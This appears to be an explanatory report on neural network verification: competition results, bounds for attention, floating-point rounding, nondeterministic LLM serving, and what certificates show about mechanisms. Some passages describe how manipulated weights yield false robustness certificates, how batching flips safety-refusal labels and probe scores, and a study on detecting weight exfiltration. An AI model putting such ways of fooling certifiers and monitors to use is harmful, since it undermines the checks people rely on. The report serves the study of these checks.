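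This result concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. The benchmark's formulas have up to 100 variables, which allows up to about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Four verifiers still settled all 100 formulas, with a time limit that averaged about 100 seconds per formula.

Until October 2026, many researchers also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. An OpenAI model then refuted it, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands. But any argument that used the hypothesis to show that verification must take exponential time has lost its support.

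The refutation does not by itself provide a fast verifier, because an algorithm can run in less than exponential time and still be far too slow in practice. Translating a network into 3-SAT also requires variables for every step of its arithmetic, and these far outnumber the undecided neurons that branch and bound has to split.

### Why cheap bounds get looser

Interval and linear bounds avoid this explosion of cases, but they get looser as networks grow. For example, suppose every layer of a deep network repeats the small network's first layer, computing x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, with added constants that keep every ReLU's input positive. Apart from the constants, two layers turn (x1, x2) into (2x1, 2x2), so a range of half-width r becomes 2r. Interval bounds double the half-width at every layer, so they give 4r. They are twice as wide as the true range after two layers, 32 times as wide after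 ten and about 1,000 times as wide after 20.

Width has a similar effect. If one input moves 10,000 neurons by up to r each, in random directions, most of the movement cancels when the next layer adds them up, leaving a change of roughly 100r. Interval bounds don't account for this cancellation, so they give a maximum change of 10,000r.

Linear bounds are exact in both examples because no neuron is undecided. In a real network, each undecided neuron adds a gap between its upper and lower line. These gaps widen the ranges in the next layer, which leaves more neurons undecided there. Branch and bound can close the gaps one neuron at a time, but each split can double the number of cases.

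Memory also limits how large a model a verifier can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard verifiers keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics card. Writing a linear bound for each of 100,000 neurons in terms of 150,528 color values takes about 15 billion coefficients, or 60 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest card available in the 2026 competition had 24 gigabytes. A verifier can process the neurons in batches, which takes longer. It can also divide the matrices among several cards, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin do with techniques from model training, but neither approach makes the bounds tighter.

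### What the 2026 competition solved

The competition report lists 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, each a network paired with a specification. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools again combined linear bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound.

Vibecheck came a close second with 2,278.6 points, well ahead of PyRAT, which came third with 1,813.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it. It settled 3,108 instances, using mostly the same techniques as other leading verifiers. AI has made it much quicker to build a good verifier, but Vibecheck did not handle much larger problems than its rivals.

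The table compares six benchmarks. It shows results for the tool that settled the most instances, by proof or counterexample, except in the vision transformer row, which shows α,β-CROWN's result.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
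| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generator and distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. If a model has only five inputs, a verifier can halve each input's range three times and get 32,768 boxes, which a graphics card can process in batches. Splitting the inputs this way is infeasible for a vision transformer with 3,072 inputs.

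Verification is also easier when the perturbation radius is tiny. Almost every neuron then keeps the same sign, so even a huge network is nearly linear and linear bounds are nearly exact. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, including those that let every pixel change. But the competition report doesn't give the size of those changes, so the result doesn't show that verifiers can handle a network of this size at a useful radius.

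Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons are undecided, which makes the same property harder to prove. The competition uses it to generate new problems from old ones.

The vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the table, but they have the lowest success rate. They have two or three layers and divide each image into 4 or 16 patches. Each proof must cover changes of up to 1/255 in every color value. The designers removed images on which an attack succeeded or simple linear bounds were enough for a proof, so the 123 proofs are out of 200 relatively hard cases.

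Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. It came tenth overall, and on a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers it proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. Its transformer proofs may be correct, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the transformer benchmark's designers removed the images with known counterexamples.

### Why attention is hard to bound

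Attention adds two difficulties that ordinary layers don't have. A transformer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors.

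Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. Let t be an input change between −1 and 1, and suppose one coordinate of a query is q = 1 + t and the matching coordinate of a key is k = 1 − t. Their product is 1 − t², which is never more than 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of q and k, which are both 0 to 2, so its upper bound on the product is 4.

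A linear verifier encloses the product between planes. Here the upper plane can be 2q or 2k, and either one still allows the product to reach 4. But their average, q + k, is also a valid upper bound, and it always equals 2 because t cancels. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use gradients to search for the best mixture of the two planes for every product in the network. Verifiers already choose the slopes for ReLU this way.

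The method was tested on transformers with one to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The perturbation set let the vector for one word move within a certain distance. With one layer, the largest distance the method could certify was about the same as for CROWN-BaF, an earlier verifier that always uses the same plane. In the best cases, it was 3.6 times as large with six layers and about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. The certificate covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within the certified distance and no other word changes.

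The second difficulty is softmax, which gives token j the weight

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

where s₁ to s_K are the scores. Raising one score lowers every other token's weight, so separate ranges for the weights lose important information. For example, take three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2, and let each exp(s) vary between 1 and 2. Each weight is then between 0.2 and 0.5. Using only the lower limits, the weighted sum of the values is at least 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises this to 0.7, but the true minimum is 0.75.

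In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) compute this minimum exactly. If all other scores stay fixed, the weighted sum only rises or only falls as one score increases, so some minimum has every score at one end of its range. That leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens. They prove that some minimum is reached by sorting the tokens by value, from lowest to highest, and giving the first few their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest. Only the cutoff varies, so there are K + 1 combinations to check. In the example, the four results are 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the minimum is 0.75.

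On a transformer that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches, this raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 20.3% to 77.8% at an L-infinity radius of 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The gain was also smaller for a complete transformer block that classified pictures of clothing, where certified accuracy at radius 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. That model's ordinary accuracy was 70.8%. All of these networks had a single block.

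In a test on artificial data, the share of examples certified fell from 18.0% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more. Part of this decline occurred because the examples became less stable. The average margin that survived attack also fell, from about 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128. The gap between that margin and the proven lower bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

The bounds on the softmax step cannot be tightened further if the verifier has only a separate range for each score. A tighter proof requires tracking how the scores depend on each other and on the values, because one change to the input affects all the scores and values.

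### Certificates for parts of a language model

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep some of this information by representing scores as polynomials in the input change. In the example with q and k, the polynomial is 1 − t², which gives the exact upper limit of 1. They use these polynomials to certify which token gets the most attention from a given attention head, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer.

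Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that attend to the first occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify each head's attention target on 60 sentences. When they allowed every coordinate of every token's vector to change by up to 0.0005, they certified one head's target on all 60 sentences and the other's on only one. They could certify neither when they allowed changes of up to 0.002. They estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word.

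For deeper layers, the researchers approximate the preceding layers by a linear function and add an allowance for the error. In practice, they estimate this error from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. They call the results sound, but a sampled estimate can miss the largest error, so the results are not strict proofs. They report no counterexample in 450 checks on two models. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while 90.9% survived attack. Each case took about 45 minutes.

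In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to read features from a model's activations. They want to prove that an autoencoder still reproduces the activations accurately when the input is reworded. Ideally, the proof would follow all allowed synonyms through the model, but verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

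They therefore run reworded sentences through the model and collect the activations at one layer. The verifier covers the convex hull of these activations, which is the smallest set that contains them and every straight line between any two of its points. The hull contains the activations from every sentence they tried, but another combination of synonyms could produce an activation outside it. The verifier tries to prove that, for every activation h in the hull, the autoencoder's reconstruction differs from h by at most δ in each coordinate.

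For layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved error bound δ was slightly below 1. That is large, since rewording the input changes the model's own activations by similar amounts. The bound grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds do not fully explain the increase.

The researchers then retrained an autoencoder for layer 6 with the verifier's bounds in the training objective. This reduced the proven limit on the error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20. The model itself may be largely responsible, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. Even a perfectly accurate autoencoder would have to reflect real changes in the model's activations.

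### Why software proofs have advanced faster

AI has expanded the reach of proofs about ordinary software much more quickly. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

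Software verification benefits from properties that can be stated exactly. For example, "the program never reads outside its own memory" has an exact meaning, and much the same statement applies to many programs. There is no such definition for "the model treats all rewordings of this request alike", so even a system that was better at finding proofs would still need a precise statement to prove.

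Programs also tend to work for reasons that a proof can use. If a loop checks for the end of a list before reading each item, one short argument proves that it never reads past the end, however long the list is. A trained network's weights come from an optimizer, and there is usually no known short reason why its decision stays the same when a particular photograph changes slightly. The verifier has to work through the numbers, often in thousands of cases.

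Some networks are designed in a way that gives a property a short proof. For example, if a model averages its output over every order of a question's options, a few lines are enough to prove that its answer doesn't depend on their order, and the proof holds for a model of any size.

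## From the verified network to the one that runs

The proof that averaging makes an answer independent of the order of the options assumes that rearranging the terms of a sum doesn't change the result. This is true of real numbers but not of the floating-point numbers computers normally use. Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed model rounds at almost every step.

### Why the order of addition matters

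Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, much like scientific notation. Single precision uses 32 bits per number and keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), it can represent only even numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ and

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the same calculation gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. A network's layers mostly compute long sums, and the software splits each sum in whatever way runs fastest on the hardware, so the same network can give slightly different results on different machines.

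Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce, given its precision, its rounding rule and any order in which it might add numbers. Verifiers also calculate in floating point, so some round lower bounds down and upper bounds up to keep the exact result within them. The deployed network's result can still fall outside those bounds.

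Suppose a verifier uses single-precision intervals to evaluate 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. Every step is exact, so the lower and upper bounds are both 1. A network that adds the same numbers in the order 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ outputs 0, which is outside those bounds. Using that order, the verifier would round 2²⁴ + 1 down for the lower bound and up for the upper bound, and get a range from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

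Szász and colleagues prove that intervals can miss the deployed output in this way whenever the environment allows every order of addition. Linear-bound methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness, because they evaluate their final formulas with intervals. A verifier could get a valid lower bound by using the order that gives the lowest output. But the researchers suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, and they show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find it.

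To test real verifiers, the researchers built versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. On one graphics-card setup, a network scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. The researchers then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images, but all ten configurations certified at least one on the network that was sensitive to precision.

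### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

These networks were deliberately built to cause false certificates, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked for them in ordinary image classifiers. The certifier under test, which other researchers had formally verified, uses exact fractions to compare the network's margin with a Lipschitz bound.

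Murray found pairs of inputs that the running network classified differently although the certifier had ruled this out. In single precision, the inputs in each pair were at most about 0.000002 apart, but in half precision, which uses 16 bits, they were up to about 0.009 apart. At the radii researchers normally use, a search in single precision found no false certificate for any test image.

This changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the weights. A manipulated digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an L2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. For a manipulated classifier of small color photographs, the search disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Rounding therefore seems a serious concern for anyone who downloads weights from a stranger,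 but a minor one for developers who trained their own single-precision network.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Szász and colleagues conclude that bound propagation is practically sound if the deployed network always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier uses that order along with the network's precision and rounding rule. The proof then holds only for that environment. A new graphics card or software library could change the order, and the verifier would then have to run again.

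Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as no running total is too large for the format. The program still rounds when it multiplies or converts numbers, but a verifier can bound each rounding error.

Murray's own method works for any order of addition. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a whole step however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant L and bounds the rounding separately. If m is the top class's lead over a rival, as the deployed network computes it, the certificate for radius ε requires

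m > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within the radius. The proof goes from the computed lead at the original input to the exact one, then to the exact lead at the changed input, and then to the computed lead there. Rounding enters at the first and last steps.

In the small network, L is 2 and the score is 0.3, so a radius of 0.1 leaves 0.1 for rounding errors, far more than single precision needs. A radius of 0.14999999 leaves only 0.00000002, and rounding just one number between 0.5 and 1 can cause a larger error.

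The error terms rely on a standard result. If no number is too large or too small for the format, rounding changes a sum of n products by at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, regardless of the order of addition. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴, so the limit for 3,072 products is about 0.02% of that sum. In half precision, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit is about 350%, which is too large to be useful.

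In single precision, the method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Accounting for rounding lowered the share of handwritten digits it certified from 95.74% to 95.50%, and the share of small color photographs from 46.12% to 18.90%. Using measurements from a double-precision run of the same network raised the share for photographs to 32.95%. Certifying an image took a few milliseconds on a laptop.

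The method certified nothing in half precision, which rules out most language models because they normally run in 16-bit formats. Murray suggests modeling chips that multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, which would reduce the error bound. The theory also does not yet cover operations that merge several steps into one, or code written for particular chips. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified.

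### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Ordinary programming mistakes can also produce false results. Ladner and colleagues list how many results from each tool in the 2026 competition were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The list does not separate false proofs from badly recorded counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples contributed to the tool's poor result.

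Rounding can make it hard to decide which verifier is wrong when two disagree. Earlier competitions let a counterexample violate the specification slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the perturbation set. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the set, and the organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of one program on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the requirement without any tolerance, any claimed proof of the property is judged wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently with other software.

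Benchmarks with known answers can expose some faulty verifiers. The competition's 3-SAT benchmark contains 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, so the organizers know which properties are true. *SoundnessBench* works in a similar way. ACT also runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the results lie within the computed bounds. A verifier can pass all of these tests and still contain an error.

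A safer approach is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For branch and bound, the proof could list the cases, along with the slopes and multipliers used to bound each one. The checker would repeat the arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover every input. For the earlier proof that h1 − h2 never exceeds 2, this means checking two cases and a few lines of algebra.

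Users would then not have to trust the verifier's code, which is especially useful when an AI system wrote it, as with Vibecheck. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A checked proof about the network in exact arithmetic would still have to allow for rounding, since Murray's counterexamples defeated a certifier that was already formally verified.

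### Identical prompts, different answers

A language-model server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test that gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was set to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, yet the test produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

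Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in answers to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, and therefore rounds differently. A common explanation is that the many processors on a graphics card finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab ruled this out because repeating a calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result. With batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that always split the sums in the same way, all 1,000 answers were identical.

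Such small differences change a token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of cases where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

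*MarginGate* (2026) reports higher rates for five open models, between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. If the changes were independent, a rate of 0.3% would leave only about 5% of 1,000-token answers unchanged. After the first change, the model continues from a different text.

Batching also affects the numbers a model uses to choose tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on four types of chip and found that token probabilities varied significantly when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, but much less when they were close to 0 or 1. *MarginGate* notes that a model's stored internal values could drift even if the tokens stay the same. A probe whose score is close to its threshold could therefore classify the same answer differently.

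These changes can affect safety behavior. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) retested 55 cases in which batching had appeared to change how a response was labeled. With a standard server, the text changed in 25 cases and the label in 22, all of them involving safety prompts. With batch-invariant kernels, neither changed in any case. The researchers selected these cases because they were likely to change, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often batching changes labels in general.

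A fixed batch size is not enough to make answers repeatable, because servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, running one request at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly. With Qwen2.5-7B, reusing stored calculations led to a different result from recomputing them in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights.

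In a separate test on math problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but overall accuracy did not detectably change.

Several systems can now make serving repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode built on batch-invariant kernels. *CoRun* (2026) keeps calculation shapes fixed instead. In a test of 32 prompts on each of three models, it gave the same output whether a prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32, though each output had at most eight tokens.

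Repeatability usually reduces speed. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one had to be repeatable, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and produced about 415 tokens per second instead of 931.

Repeatable serving makes the deployed model a single fixed function, which a verifier could in principle follow step by step. Rounding still makes that function different from the one the model would compute in exact arithmetic. A proof about the exact model applies to the deployed one only if the margin is larger than the worst rounding error, and nobody has a useful bound on that error for a large language model in 16-bit arithmetic.

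### What else has to stay fixed

A certificate for a decision applies to one set of weights, so further training invalidates it unless someone proves that the change is too small to matter. If the certificate is for a probe, it also depends on the probe's weights and threshold. A developer can record a cryptographic hash of the model's weight file, a short code that will almost certainly differ if the file changes.

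Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes the network too. Rounding the small network's constants to the nearest quarter leaves the weights of 1 and −1 unchanged but turns 0.7 into 0.75. The score at the reference input falls from 0.3 to 0.25, and the largest radius at which the decision is stable falls from 0.15 to 0.125. A certificate for a radius of 0.14 would therefore be correct for the original network but false for the quantized one. The verifier has to analyze the quantized weights or bound the difference between the two versions.

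Unless the proof allows for every possible rounding error, the certificate must also specify the hardware and serving software, including how the server forms batches and reuses stored calculations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics cards can significantly change responses, especially for reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

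Preprocessing determines what a certified radius means to a user. If a program divides brightness values by 0.25 before they enter the network, a radius of 0.5 measured after that step covers a change of only 0.125 in the original image. Cropping, resizing and file compression cause similar problems. The verified set must contain everything these steps could produce from the images a user is allowed to submit. For text, the equivalent steps are splitting it into tokens and inserting it into the model's chat template.

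The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is part of the input even though users don't see it. If it includes today's date, the input changes every day, so a certificate has to cover every date or it will apply for only one day. Earlier messages in the conversation and tool results are also part of the input.

Retrieved text is harder to control. Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. Rewording a question can change which documents the search returns, so changing one word may change whole paragraphs of the model's input. A certificate for rewordings would have to cover the search as well as the model, and adding documents to the collection could invalidate the certificate.

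### What an outsider can certify

Someone who can only send requests to a model can still disprove a claim that it is stable. They should send both the original prompt and the reworded one several times, because a single changed answer might come from batching rather than the rewording. They can also bound the failure rate for prompts drawn at random from a stated source, but the bound applies only to the service as it was during the test.

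Randomized smoothing needs only a model's answers, so an outsider could apply it to an image classifier by submitting noisy copies of a picture and taking the most common answer. The certificate would apply to this voting system, not the classifier itself. Each image would require about 100,000 requests with Cohen and colleagues' settings, and the certificate would become invalid if the provider changed the model.

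Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates require the model's weights. An outsider also can't certify a representation that the service doesn't return, because the activations can change even when the answers don't. If the service returns embeddings, methods such as center smoothing can certify a smoothed version of them.

Outsiders also have few ways to check which model is answering. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a seed setting and a system fingerprint to help users track changes. The provider supplies the fingerprint, so an unchanged fingerprint doesn't prove that nothing changed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds and found occasional differences, concentrated at a few token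 positions.

Anyone can download and certify public weights, but the certificate may not apply to a copy that a company hosts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open model can perform differently across providers, which is consistent with differences in chat templates, quantization and serving software. For a closed model, an auditor with access to the weights could check a proof on the public's behalf. Users would still need evidence that the provider is serving those weights in the configuration the auditor checked.

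## What a certificate says about two decisions being the same

A proof that two decisions are "the same" may establish less than people assume, even after an auditor has checked it and confirmed that the provider runs exactly the network it covers. A bank's model might refuse two loans because both applicants earn too little, or it might refuse one for low income and the other because a form is missing. A certificate for the label does not distinguish between these cases.

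The table lists five things that "the same" could mean, roughly from the easiest to certify to the hardest.

| Claim about two inputs | What it requires | Methods that can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | The same class wins | Bound propagation, randomized smoothing, built-in invariance |
| Similar score | The scores differ by at most a stated amount | Bound propagation, Lipschitz bounds |
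| Similar representation | The vectors at a chosen layer differ by at most a stated distance or angle | Bounds on hidden layers, center smoothing, averaged embeddings |
| Same mechanism | The same parts of the network produce both outputs in the same way | Proofs about circuits, in part |
| Same reasons | The same considerations count toward both decisions | None in general |

### What follows from what

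Two inputs with the same label can have very different scores. The small network puts both (0.36, 0.2) and (5, 0.2) in class A, with scores of 0.02 and 9.3. A company that uses the score to decide which cases a person should review would need a separate certificate for the score. Similar scores guarantee the same label only if the difference between them is smaller than the margin.

Similar scores are also weak evidence that the representations are similar. In the small network, the representation can move a long way while the score stays at 0.3. Inferring similar scores from similar representations is much more reliable, because a limit on how far the representation moves also limits the change in any linear readout with known weights. A limit on the angle alone doesn't limit that change, since the vector could shrink without turning.

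If two representations are identical, every later step is identical too, because the later layers receive the same numbers. In a language model, the vectors of all the tokens must match, since later layers combine them. But the earlier layers may have produced those numbers in different ways. In the small network, (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both score 0.3. For (0.5, 0.2), both neurons are on and x2 cancels out, so the score is 2x1 − 0.7. For (0.2, 0.8), the second neuron is off and the score is x1 + x2 − 0.7. Raising x2 by 0.1 leaves the first score at 0.3 but lifts the second to 0.4, so the two decisions depend on the inputs in different ways even though they have the same label and score.

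### Proofs that a circuit accounts for the output

Researchers who study mechanisms look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, such as neurons or filters, that reproduces the network's behavior on a task when researchers replace the values of all the other parts, commonly with zeros or averages. This replacement is called patching. Researchers usually check the circuit on a sample of inputs.

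A circuit can match the network perfectly on the sample and still fail on nearby inputs. Suppose someone keeps only h1 in the small network and fixes h2 at 0.3, its value for the reference input. The circuit then computes x1 + x2 − 0.4, which gives the correct score of 0.3 for that input. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the true value of h2 ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the circuit's score can be wrong by up to 0.2.

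Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove a limit on this error for every input in a region Z:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for all z in Z.

f_G is the network, f_C is the circuit with everything outside it fixed, and δ is the tolerance. The method joins the network to a copy of itself in which the parts outside the circuit are fixed, and feeds both the same input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then bounds the difference between the two outputs. The search for a small circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove that the difference stays within δ.

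They compared this with a search that checks only sampled inputs, using image classifiers for four datasets. All the verified circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of the sampled circuits did, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits were only slightly larger. For CIFAR-10 they averaged 19 filters, compared with 16 for the sampled circuits, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

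A circuit can also fail when the replacement values change. A second experiment tested whether circuits still worked for every combination of values that the parts outside the circuit could take on inputs in the region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by replacing those parts with zeros or averages passed.

These proofs have about the same limits as ordinary verification. They cover small neighborhoods of particular images, on networks similar to those in the verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. The GPT-2 certificates described earlier also concern a mechanism, but a much narrower one, namely which token an attention head attends to most.

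A proved circuit need not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1. It uses "exclusive or", written ⊕, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network combines six parts:

x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) ⊕ (x2 ⊕ x2).

Everything except the first part cancels, so the output is always x2, and the first part alone is a perfect circuit. But the second and fourth parts together, x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2), also equal x2 for every input, though neither does alone. These two circuits have no part in common, and a proof that one of them is sufficient doesn't show that the network relies on it more than on the other.

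The same example shows why a search can stop too early. The first three parts form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together leaves the first, which works alone. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this under two conditions. The circuit must stay correct for every replacement value from a region at least as large as Z, and any combination of values that the parts can take separately must also be possible together. Adding parts to a correct circuit then never breaks it, so the search ends with a circuit from which no part or group of parts can be removed while keeping it correct.

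If the region contains two inputs, the proof shows that the same parts suffice for both, to within δ. Those parts may still compute the result differently for each input. For example, the whole small network is trivially a perfect circuit for (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), although it computes their scores by different formulas.

For a ReLU network, a verifier can sometimes prove the stronger result that no neuron switches on or off within a region, which means the network applies the same linear formula to every input there. The small network meets this condition within 0.1 of the reference input, where the score is always 2x1 − 0.7, so any two decisions in that square have the same mechanism in a strict sense. In a large network, some neuron will switch unless the region is tiny.

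### What the same reasons would require

Some researchers formalize the reason for a decision as a "sufficient reason", which Hadad and colleagues explain is a set of input features that preserves the prediction when held fixed. Suppose each input to the small network can change by up to 0.2. For the reference input (0.5, 0.2), fixing x1 guarantees class A, but fixing x2 does not. For (0.2, 0.8), fixing either one is enough. Both decisions therefore have x1 as a sufficient reason, and the second also has x2.

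This definition makes reasons provable, at least for small networks, but it covers only part of what people usually mean by a reason. For an image classifier, for example, a sufficient reason is a set of pixels. Someone who asks why a chatbot refused two requests wants to know whether it recognized a danger in both or reacted to an alarming word in one of them.

One way to test whether two decisions have the same grounds is to make the same relevant change to both inputs and see whether the decisions respond alike. In the small network, raising x2 immediately separates the two cases. A certificate would have to compare four runs, each input with and without the change, and define the change exactly. That is possible for "raise x2 by 0.1", but there is no exact definition of "remove the danger but keep the wording" or "reword the request but keep the meaning". A proof that two requests lead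 to the same refusal therefore doesn't show whether the same reasons produced both.

### Following two runs at once

An ordinary certificate fixes one input in advance and covers its neighbors. Comparing any two inputs requires letting both vary. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) gives fairness as an example: two job applicants who differ in a sensitive attribute such as age or gender, but are otherwise nearly alike, should get the same decision. This is called a relational property, or hyperproperty, because it takes a pair of inputs to violate it.

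The standard method is self-composition. The verifier makes two copies of the network, gives one input to each, and treats the pair as a single larger network. Bounding each output separately discards almost all the information about how the inputs are related. For example, two inputs to the small network might both be within 0.1 of the reference and differ by at most 0.01 in each coordinate. Each score is between 0.1 and 0.5, so separate bounds allow the scores to differ by up to 0.4.

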